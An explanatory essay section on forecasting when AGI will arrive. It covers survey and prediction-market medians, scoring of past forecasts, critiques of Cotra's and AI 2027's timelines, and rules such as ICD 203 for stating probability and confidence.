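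Forecasting websites have shown the same long-run movement towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates using the definitions of "weak" and "strong" AGI on Metaculus, a site where members of the public post probabilities, shortened from about 50 years to about five, counting from 2025. In late July 2026, the site listed median dates of August 2028 for the weaker milestone and October 2032 for the stronger. Those dates fall either side of the earlier estimate of about 2030, so this rough comparison shows no further movement towards earlier dates by that summer. Sarma and colleagues treat the agreement between surveys, forecasting sites and models as a stronger signal because the methods are independent, but they are only partly independent, since Metaculus forecasters can read the surveys and everyone reads about the same new models.

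### What "2050" leaves out

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, regularly surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists, alongside a group of superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the April and May 2026 round, in which the median expert expected AGI by 2050.

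The panel answered two questions. The first was how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. The second was when this will happen *if* it happens, and here the median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. To get the chance that it happens at all by a given date, multiply the two:

| By | Chance, assuming it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
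|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

So 2050 is not the median year as section 1 defines it. The overall chance reaches 50% somewhere around 2057 or 2058, if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. (The sum is rough, because it multiplies the medians of two separate questions, and no particular expert need have given both answers.)

"Experts expect AGI in 2050" misleads both people hoping for a late date and people hoping for an early one, because it leaves out the probabilities. The panel's answers imply a 60% chance that 2050 ends without AGI and a 20% chance that AGI is here by 2039, early enough to matter to anyone planning a career or a power grid.

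It also leaves out the definition, which is demanding. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A majority of the panel then has to agree that these conditions are met, which could take a while. The Forecasting Research Institute does not summarise the definition consistently. A footnote to the same post describes it as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, which is a much higher standard than the 90th percentile.

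The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047. Their agreement with the experts is mildly reassuring, but the two groups could easily share the same mistakes.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting two points of the distribution instead of the median year. For example, a report could say that surveyed experts think it unlikely (20%) that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, but that it probably will be (80%) by 2103. For readers who need something simpler, the paper suggests saying that full automation is "most likely" to become feasible between those years. The first version is clearly better than a median, but the second omits the 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048, which a government would most need to know.

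### A vote share reported as a probability

In 2025 the institute published an incorrect figure that no disclaimer would have fixed. In its first report on the panel, it said that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. It put the chance of the slow scenario at 28%.

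But the experts were estimating what percentage of the panel would say, in December 2030, that each scenario came closest to what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. If experts give the share they expect on average, two of them could both answer 23% for "rapid" while disagreeing about whether rapid progress is possible. The first is certain that progress will be slow, but expects 23% of her colleagues to be so impressed by it that they choose "rapid" anyway. The second thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel will choose "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody will.

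A forum reader noticed the problem. The reader had earlier pointed out that the report also left out the words "came closest", which matter because reality could come closest to a scenario without matching much of it. The critic titotal, whose objections to the *AI 2027* model appear in section 2, agreed with the reader, wrote a full explanation and discussed it with the institute. The institute then changed the report to a clumsier wording that states what the experts actually predicted. It now says that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

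The 80% figure from 2026 also depends on a vote, but it is a probability: the estimated chance that more than half the panel would agree.

### Forecasts for 2025

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed predictions of human-level AI that people had made since the middle of the twentieth century. The most common predictions put it 15 to 25 years ahead, and experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like those that had already failed. This is good evidence that people used to name dates without much basis. It is weaker evidence about today's forecasters, who have years of measurements to extrapolate and often publish probabilities, but it is still a reason to be wary of predictions that human-level AI is about 20 years away.

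A later exercise tested more modest claims. Around the start of 2025 a group called AI Digest asked people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of that year, and 421 did. Epoch AI compared their median answers with what happened:

| Question | When the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
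| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

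The forecasters did well on the benchmarks, though later entrants had less to extrapolate on FrontierMath. OpenAI's o3 model raised the score from 2% to 24% while the survey was open. The forecasters underestimated the Cybench score, partly because some of them thought companies would avoid advertising a model that was good at hacking.

The forecasters did worse on developments outside the laboratory. Revenue was nearly twice what they forecast. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that this explains only part of the error. Many forecasters assumed that revenue would grow two to three times a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the true end-of-2024 figure of about $6.4 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8 times. The forecasters also overestimated public concern by a factor of roughly three.

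The table can't show whether these people were calibrated, because it contains only medians, without intervals. As a crude check, if the medians were good, the outcome should have been above about half of them. It was above five of the seven, which could easily be luck.

The survey did ask for some probabilities. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for its models' autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% each time would have scored. Three questions are far too few to show that the forecasters were bad at forecasting, particularly when one company decided all three outcomes.

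The graders had ties to the survey. Epoch AI wrote its review with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, which ran the survey. Epoch AI describes the survey as tracking something like the worldview of *AI 2027*. The forecasters mostly came through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and half of them expected machines to do every task by 2030. But most of the outcomes are published numbers that anyone can look up, so a biased grader could have done little to change the result.

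The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which is more senior and expects AGI much later, has so far been too cautious about benchmarks. In the spring 2026 round, panellists forecast the longest software task, as measured by METR, that any AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the growth that the experts had expected over eight months appeared in less than three weeks. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

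### *AI 2027* against its own schedule

*AI 2027* was unusually easy to check because its authors had dated many of its events. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the authors judged progress to be running at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace. In their August update, they revised this to between 70 and 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them.

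At two-thirds of the scenario's pace, events take one and a half times as long to arrive. Something the scenario placed in December 2026, 20 months after publication, would come after 30 months, in October 2027. At 90% it would come in February 2027, eight months earlier. The range also depends on several judgements the authors made. In August they dropped some older predictions, so the new figure isn't strictly comparable with the one from February. They had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research when the scenario began, which made reality look further behind on that measure. They counted public attention to AI as their worst numerical miss, but wondered whether they had chosen a bad way to measure it. They also conceded that China had not merged its AI projects as it did in the scenario.

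Running behind the scenario is not the same as being wrong. The authors expected reality to be slower, so their medians make a better comparison. The scenario reaches AI that beats humans at everything by the end of 2027, about 33 months after publication. Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, or roughly 39 and 75 months. If progress ran at a steady fraction of the scenario's pace, Kokotajlo's median implied about 85% and Lifland's about 44%. A pace of 70 to 90% is therefore close to what Kokotajlo expected, and much faster than Lifland did. (A steady pace is a big assumption, since the story speeds up sharply in 2027.)

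The grade changed again in November 2026, after METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was going about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes the forecasters' conclusion that, if METR is right, this acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo had given such a speed-up about a 4% chance, so his Brier score on that question is 0.92. Lifland moved his median for an AI that can take over AI research from around 2030 to 2027.

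The evidence behind this is hard for anyone else to check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the most important data from the report, saying it could help competitors. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and the measurements behind it are scores on well-specified tests. The company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, described in section 4, suggest the opposite. Both could be right if AI is improving faster than ever on tidy problems while its progress on untidy ones lags. Whether AI is ahead of or behind schedule would then depend on which kind of problem the grader counts.

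### What a good year shows about AGI dates

Success on one-year questions is not a good reason to believe the same person's date for AGI. Epoch AI split the forecasters in the 2025 survey into those who expected machines to do every task by 2030 and those who expected it later. The first group made bolder benchmark forecasts, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. (The second group did slightly better, by a margin that could be chance.) In terms of the calculation in section 3, a year of results multiplied the odds between their views by a factor close to one, so those results can't show which group is right about AGI.

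Forecasters who disagree about when AGI will arrive can both predict benchmark scores well, because much of their disagreement is about what benchmarks mean. Lifland expects AGI far sooner than Ege Erdil does, but Epoch AI points out that a large part of their disagreement is about how well benchmark scores track progress towards AGI, not how fast the scores will rise. Correct benchmark forecasts can't settle that. RE-Bench, for example, gives an AI a self-contained problem with quick feedback, while a real research project may involve millions of lines of code and months of not knowing whether an idea works. The 2025 forecasters predicted RE-Bench scores well but were poor at predicting revenue, the survey's closest measure of how useful AI had become. AI companies earned far more than even this enthusiastic group expected, so the error doesn't favour the sceptics.

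Skill at one-year forecasts may also not transfer to longer ones, as section 4 noted, because a forecaster can do well over one year just by extending a trend that has held for several. To forecast an AGI date in the 2040s, she has to judge whether the trend will last another fifteen or twenty years, and one-year forecasts give her no practice at that.

A poor record is more informative, but forecasters and readers should be careful about how much they adjust later forecasts because of it. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because the group now expected less of a speed-up from AI before then. Within a year, METR was reporting a bigger speed-up than the group had allowed for, and in November the group moved its dates sharply earlier. If METR's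 estimate holds, the December model overcorrected; if not, the November revision will be the mistake.

Counting only one kind of error gives a distorted picture of who can forecast. Sceptics remember the predicted dates that passed without AGI, so a forecaster can avoid their criticism by always saying 2060. Always saying next year avoids criticism from enthusiasts, who remember the benchmarks that were beaten years ahead of schedule. The two errors also harm different people. A government that believed a date that was too late has no plan when the systems arrive. If the date was too early, the government may have spent money and used emergency powers needlessly, and it will find it harder to persuade anybody the next time.

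## Rules proposed for stating confidence

A forecaster may wonder whether to publish a date at all if it can do harm by being too early or too late. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people would often do better to say that they don't know. Toby Ord recommends giving a broad range. Official rules used by intelligence agencies, climate scientists and securities lawyers might help those who do publish, as might informal rules developed by bloggers and grant-makers.

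### Cotra's median of 2050

Ajeya Cotra hedged her forecast heavily in 2020, and people still reduced it to a single year. Her employer, Open Philanthropy, had asked her when human-level AI would arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* credits the foundation with $20 billion and probably most of the money in AI safety. As Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains, Cotra made several guesses at how much computation it would take to train such a system, for instance by comparing it with the human brain. She then projected when developers would have that much.

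Her median was 2050. She also published conservative and aggressive versions, which *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* sets side by side:

| | Conservative | Central | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) warned that there "may well be some errors" in the report. She asked people not to share it widely in a "low-bandwidth way", such as by posting the main graphs on Twitter, and said that it did not yet represent the foundation's institutional view.

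Readers mostly remembered the median. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) wrote that the foundation's position had seemed to centre on AGI being 30 years away, and that such beliefs had controlled its funding. A commenter with some inside knowledge agreed that a median of about 30 years was a fair summary of the foundation's view in 2020, although it "throws away tons of detail". The commenter doubted that this view had much effect on grants for technical research, because people prefer to act on short timelines, where they have more influence.

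"AGI by 2050" also changes the milestone. Cotra was forecasting software that could speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to 20 or 30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. Someone could expect AGI much sooner and still find her date reasonable. One participant in the 2025 discussion gave a median of around 2045 for her milestone.

Yudkowsky would still have objected if she had been quoted more fully, because he considers statements such as "I do concede 10% AGI probability by 2036" part of the problem. He imagines a ship that has hit an iceberg. A few passengers are starting to listen to him shouting to get to the lifeboats when someone in a much more expensive suit announces a 10% chance that the ship will take on enough water to sink as early as next week. He has a point that a small probability from a respected source can reassure people. But the announcement sounds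 absurd only because we already know that the ship is sinking, so his real complaint is that the number was wrong. An expert who believes 10% can't be expected to say 90%, and 10% should be enough to send most passengers looking for a lifeboat.

Cotra's estimate was probably too low, although nobody can be sure before the milestone arrives. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective compares her assumptions with later data and finds that the effective computing power available for training grew about 10.7-fold a year, when she had expected about 3.6-fold. A millionfold increase takes nearly 11 years at her rate and less than six at the actual rate. Most of the error came from her estimate of how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for training. Cotra wrote in her report that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this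 than on any other main part of the model.

That caveat was honest and specific, and it identified the input that caused the error, but the distribution hardly reflected it. According to the retrospective, Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. One critic, Marius Hobbhahn, had noticed that the model used single values for some core inputs that should have had ranges. An author who admits she barely looked into an important input should also widen her forecast, because otherwise the forecast contradicts the caveat.

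### Saying "I don't know"

Yudkowsky advises that saying "I don't know" is better than "saying a bunch of wrong stuff". He also thinks an elaborate model can make a guess look like a finding. An example came up in the 2025 discussion, when a forecaster, apparently Kokotajlo, recalled changing the settings in Cotra's spreadsheet to ones he found more accurate and getting a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, people don't admit that they start from an intuition and then look for settings to match. The forecaster replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, but he agreed that they still played a central role and promised to say so more loudly in future.

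Yudkowsky's critics answered that he had implied dates of his own, and *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* includes the details. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. In December 2022 he tweeted that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance" of their child living to see kindergarten. A commenter took "a fair chance" to mean 50% and worked out a median of late 2028. The tweet is too vague to support that much precision, since Yudkowsky could reasonably say that he meant 30% or 70%.

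Cotra's forecast can be scored this way, but the tweet can't. If her milestone arrives by the end of 2036, her 18% earns a poor Brier score of 0.67. If it doesn't, she scores 0.03. Another commenter thought it wrong to reward people for joking predictions when others had written 100-page reports. When pressed, though, Yudkowsky did make one claim that could have turned out wrong, telling Cotra that her timelines were too long. So far that looks right, but it was less useful than her forecast to anyone who had to plan, because "too long" could mean by five years or by twenty-five.

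"I don't know" is a good answer to when a breakthrough will happen if the forecaster has no more information than her readers and isn't asking them to do anything. It is much less satisfactory if she wants them to act urgently, since she must then think an early breakthrough is fairly likely. She should say how likely, even if her answer is as rough as "between 20% and 60% by 2035".

### Ord's case for a broad range

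Ord also likes "we don't know". In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he called it the best single summary of when AI will arrive, but unlike Yudkowsky, he then gave numbers. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from about three years to more than 100 years away. Transformative AI here means AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that has at least doubled the speed of scientific progress.

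An essay for Forethought argues that forecasters should respond to disagreement among experts by giving a wide range. Anyone with a narrow forecast must think it very unlikely that equally well-informed people on the other side see things more clearly, although "that actually happens half the time". The essay also points out that the best-known forecasters on both sides have wide distributions.

This is a good argument about what to believe, but if every forecaster adjusts towards the others before publishing, readers may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. A commenter on the essay deals with this by stating probabilities closer to those he would hold without deferring to anyone, and saying that he does so. Forecasters could easily publish both their independent and their adjusted probabilities.

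Ord's practical argument is that people treat a named year as a deadline. If the year passes without the predicted event, they may dismiss the forecaster and everyone associated with her. He expects some of this in 2027. No experiment described in section 5 tested a single named year, but participants judged forecasts mainly by whether the outcome fell inside the stated range, so his prediction is plausible.

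A reader of the Forethought essay asked how to explain a distribution to friends who don't think in statistics. He had been telling them that he didn't know when AI would arrive but that it "could well be between 2030 and 2040", and they seemed to find this hopelessly vague. Ord thought the wording was pretty good, but suggested saying that leading forecasters can't exclude a date before 2030 and think AI will "probably" arrive before 2040. The reader replied that this might work for policymakers but would work less well for his friends.

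Ord's sentence is short and has no single year for people to treat as a deadline, but it leaves out the probabilities. Someone who gives AI a 3% or a 45% chance before 2030 can't rule it out, and "probably" could mean 55% or 90%. The sentence also isn't true of all the leading forecasters, since Ege Erdil, Ord's example of someone with long timelines, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord could have used his own numbers. He wrote in March 2026 that he saw about a one in five chance within five years, so he could tell a minister, "I'd say one in five by early 2031, and even odds by 2038," which is no harder to understand.

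More seriously, a bare range can hide an urgent risk. The commenter who avoids deferring gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He thinks most people should focus on these early dates, because they can do more good if AI comes soon and much of the work would still be useful if it came later. An official who heard only "some time between next year and the next century" would not know that anyone held this view. She might also commit what Astral Codex Ten calls the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, reasoning that since nobody knows what will happen, everything will probably stay normal.

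Ord thinks governments pay far too little attention to early dates. In the interview, he extends his volcano comparison from section 4, saying that the town needs both an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts within a year and earthworks in case it takes ten. But the mayor needs to know the chance of an eruption within a year to decide how much to spend on each. A forecaster who publishes a range should therefore state the probability of an early date separately.

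### Official standards for likelihood and confidence

American intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which the Director of National Intelligence issued in its present form in 2015. Like the IPCC, it gives probability words fixed meanings, but the meanings are different:

| Term | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
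| Roughly even chance (ICD 203) or about as likely as not (IPCC) | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |

An intelligence analyst would call Cotra's 18% by 2036 "very unlikely", while a climate scientist would call it only "unlikely". A 60% chance is "likely" on the intelligence scale but not on the climate scale. An AI forecaster who uses these words has to say which scale she means, so she might as well give the percentage.

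Readers need to see the percentages in the text, even when they have been told to expect a particular scale. *Verbal probabilities*, mentioned in section 5, reports an experiment in which 924 people read ICD 203's terms. When the text included the percentages in brackets, 66% of interpretations matched the directive, compared with 32% when readers had no guidance. Letting readers click on a table or hover over the word to see the percentages did not help much.

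Under ICD 203, analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The directive uses "likelihood" for the chance of the event and "confidence" for the strength of the analysis, including how good the sources are and how well the analyst understands the subject. Combining them can confuse readers. "We have low confidence that AGI is likely by 2035" could mean that AGI probably won't arrive by then, or that it probably will but the evidence is thin. Two sentences prevent the confusion: "AGI is likely (about 60%) by the end of 2035. We have low confidence in this estimate because it depends on two years of data." Under the directive, analysts should also explain what makes them uncertain and, where appropriate, what developments would make them more or less so.

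The IPCC also has a separate confidence scale, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. Unless it states otherwise, the IPCC normally uses likelihood terms only for findings in which it has high confidence. That rule may suit climate science, but AI forecasters who followed it strictly might never publish a probability, because their evidence is limited and they disagree with one another. Ord thinks scientists' usual practice of staying silent until the evidence is strong is wrong for AI, because the stakes are high and policymakers need whatever partial evidence exists. ICD 203 is the better model here, since it lets analysts state a probability while admitting that the basis for it is weak.

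In the US, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies a "safe harbour" when investors sue over forward-looking statements that turn out wrong. A company can qualify by identifying the statement as forward-looking and adding "meaningful cautionary statements" that name important factors that could make the results differ materially from the forecast. Congress made clear when it passed the law that boilerplate warnings would not be enough. A company can also be protected if the investor fails to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading.

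The safe harbour covers only certain companies that already file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and people who speak for them, and it applies only to private lawsuits. It excludes statements made in connection with a company's initial public offering, so Anthropic presumably could not use it for the medical promises in its November 2026 video for investors. It also does not cover essays by researchers. Its purpose is to decide who pays when a forecast fails rather than to help readers understand the forecast, and a cautionary statement can qualify without including any probabilities.

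Still, the distinction between meaningful and boilerplate warnings is worth borrowing. A boilerplate warning, such as "Actual AI progress may differ materially from this forecast", applies to every forecast. Readers can learn what to watch and how much it matters from a meaningful one, such as "If the supply of advanced chips stopped growing, I would move my median from 2035 to about 2042".

### Reasoning transparency, epistemic status and resilience

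Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, set out an influential informal standard in *Reasoning Transparency* (2017). He asks authors to open with a summary that links to the supporting sections, to indicate which considerations matter most to the conclusion, and to say how confident they are in their main claims and what support they have. A close reading of the main studies and the word of a friend in the field are both acceptable support, as long as the author tells readers which it is.

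Cotra's report is a fairly good example of the standard. Because she described her evidence on algorithms so frankly, a blogger called Nostalgebraist could point out that this part of the model deserved extra skepticism. An analyst could later put newer figures into a revised version of the model, which then gave 2030. Neither would have been possible if the report had given only its median, 2050. But only people who read the long technical report benefited, and the median reached many who didn't read it. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* describes a remedy. In the commenter's own report, different reasonable assumptions gave answers that varied by a factor of more than 1,000. The commenter explained this in the introduction, then concentrated on how to respond to different possible events.

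An "epistemic status" note is a shorter version of the same idea. Common on LessWrong and related sites, it is a line at the top of a blog post that tells readers how seriously to take the post, such as "Epistemic status: speculative, written in an afternoon." In the 2025 discussion someone, apparently Yudkowsky, wrote that he probably would not have objected to Cotra's estimate if the foundation had labelled it "Obviously wrong but maybe somebody builds on it someday". That label would have worked because nobody could accept it and still be confident in 2050 as the date. Most such notes are much milder, and "speculative" is compatible with nearly any probability. Readers also miss the note when someone quotes only a sentence from the middle of the post.

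In *Use Resilience, Instead of Imprecision, to Communicate Uncertainty* (2020), Gregory Lewis argues that someone whose best estimate is 37% shouldn't replace it with "roughly 40%" or "fairly unlikely" to show that she is unsure. The vaguer wording loses information about the estimate without telling readers how unsure she is. He recommends that she give the 37% along with its resilience (section 4), which here means how far she would expect it to move with, say, another hour's thought.

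Good evidence supports the first half of his advice. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to match common verbal categories, including those used by intelligence analysts, and found that rounding consistently made them less accurate. AGI forecasters may have less precision to lose, since nobody has shown that they can tell 37% from 40%. But replacing 18% with "unlikely" loses much more than that, because on the IPCC's scale the word also covers 1%.

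### Which advice has evidence behind it

In the table below, "direct" means researchers tested the advice, or something very close to it, on real readers or forecasts. None of these tests used forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone.

| Advice | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Print the percentage beside a probability word | More readers understand the word as intended | Direct |
| Put likelihood and confidence in separate sentences (ICD 203) | Apparently untested | Inference |
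| Name specific ways to be wrong (safe harbour) | A pointed warning changed investors' expectations; the standard one didn't | Direct for fund advertisements, inference for AI |
| Explain the support for each claim (Muehlhauser) | Critics found and corrected the weak input in Cotra's model | One case |
| Add an epistemic status note | General disclaimers on chatbots made little difference | Inference, and discouraging for vague notes |
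| Give a precise number (Lewis) | Rounding made forecasts less accurate | Direct |
| State how far the number could move (Lewis) | It affected professionals' decisions | Some direct evidence |
| Give a range (Ord) | Little or no loss of trust, but many readers assume every year in it is equally likely | Direct, with a drawback |
| Say "I don't know" (Yudkowsky) | People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure" | Direct for ratings of advisers only |

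The evidence on resilience comes from survey experiments in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018). National security professionals evaluated risky proposals differently depending on how much new information might change an estimate, and they distinguished this from the reliability of the evidence. General readers may make that distinction less easily and, as noted in section 5, may just think the author sounds unsure.

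Yudkowsky cares about whether readers end up with false beliefs, but the experiments measured what people thought of the adviser, so the low rating for "I don't know" doesn't refute him. A forecaster could be right to accept a worse rating, but she usually doesn't have to, since the experiments found that advisers could state their uncertainty as a probability without being rated worse.

### One forecast, rewritten four times

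Suppose a forecaster writes in January 2027 about AI that can do almost any remote job. She gives it a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2035 and 85% by the end of 2060, leaving 15% for later or never. Her draft is titled "AI 2028" and begins, "This is very speculative, but 2028 is the most likely year."

The sentence may well be true. If her probability is spread evenly within each period, 2027 and 2028 have 7.5% each, the years from 2029 to 2035 have 5% each, and later years have 1.4%. A small tilt would make 2028 the likeliest year, at about 8%. Yet in the road-cost experiments people took "most likely" to mean around 70%, so her opening could leave readers wrong by a factor of nearly nine. She should drop the modal year and use this title:

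> When Will AI Be Able to Do Almost Any Remote Job? A 15% Chance by 2028, 50% by 2035

The title alone has to state the milestone and a probability for every year it mentions. An editor shortening it will probably cut everything after the question mark, leaving a question with no date. Cutting "AI 2028: A 15% Chance" at the colon would leave the year without its probability. The word "chance" has to stay, because "15% by 2028" could mean 15% of the jobs. The forecaster includes 2028 to show the early risk and 2035 so that nobody mistakes 2028 for her median. If she is writing a scenario set in 2028 and wants a short title, she should leave the year out, which would also have avoided much of the argument over *AI 2027*.

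The first sentence has room for a definition and the late date:

> I think there is a 15% chance that by the end of 2028 AI will be able to do at least 95% of the jobs people now do remotely, a 50% chance by the end of 2035 and an 85% chance by the end of 2060.

A reporter who quotes only part of this forecast will still have a percentage attached to each date. "I think" shows that the forecast is one person's view, and "will be able to" makes clear that she isn't predicting mass redundancies by then. She chose 95% because, as Ord pointed out in the comments on his essay, a forecast about 99% or 100% of jobs can depend on the last few, such as those that people reserve for humans for legal reasons, which are a poor measure of how powerful AI is.

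People may disagree about whether the sentence's three probabilities are too many. One commenter on Ord's essay suggested reporting three to five points of a distribution, as American colleges do with applicants' test scores. The reader who had asked about his friends thought three numbers would confuse more than 90% of people. For those people, the forecaster could say "about one in seven by 2028, and even odds by 2035".

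Her note on method should come straight after this:

> These are my final probabilities, and they allow for governments slowing AI down. My model gives a 25% chance by the end of 2028. I think there is an even chance that the model is badly wrong, because it assumes that AI which passes tests can also do jobs. If it is wrong, I would say 5%, so my final figure is 15%. Good results in trials of real office work this year would raise that to about 22%, and bad results would lower it to about 8%.

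The arithmetic is 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 5% = 15%, so her main doubt has already changed the number, as Cotra's doubt about algorithms should have changed hers. The final figure is the most important part of the note, because a reporter might quote only the model's 25%. She can reduce that risk by writing "My model gives 25%, which I think is too high". Her last sentence repeats the 15% because "I have low confidence in this", quoted alone, would sound as if she thought AI was unlikely. If she had assumed that governments would *not* slow AI down, she would have to state that condition in the first sentence rather than in the note.

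A year later, 2027 has ended without the milestone and she has learned nothing else that changes her mind. Half of her 15% was for 2027 and has gone, so she divides each remaining probability by 92.5%:

| By the end of | January 2027 | January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 15% | 8% |
| 2035 | 50% | 46% |
| 2060 | 85% | 84% |

Her median has moved from the end of 2035 to the autumn of 2038. A newspaper could truthfully report that she has put AI back by nearly three years, although all that happened was an uneventful year that she had thought 92.5% likely. The long, flat tail of her distribution turns a change of four percentage points into a change of three years. Her update should therefore compare probabilities for the same date:

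> I now think there is a 46% chance that AI will be able to do almost any remote job by the end of 2035, down from 50% last January. I lowered my estimate only because 2027 passed without this happening.

An update must give the old figure, the new figure and the reason for the change, all for the same milestone, so that it can be understood on its own. It should also report changes in the forecast separately from changes in how solid the forecast is. The AI Futures Project did this in its August 2026 update, reporting that its timelines had become slightly shorter and that better modelling and evidence had made the group "somewhat more confident". But someone who saw only that phrase could think the group had become surer that AGI was close. A wording such as "New evidence would now move our forecast less" is harder to misread.

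Publishing the full set of probabilities each time, rather than only the median, also helps readers catch mistakes. When Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she also gave a 35% chance by 2036 and 60% by 2050. One reader worked out that this meant almost 4 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040, then only 1 a year for the next decade, and asked why the yearly chance would fall so steeply just after her median.
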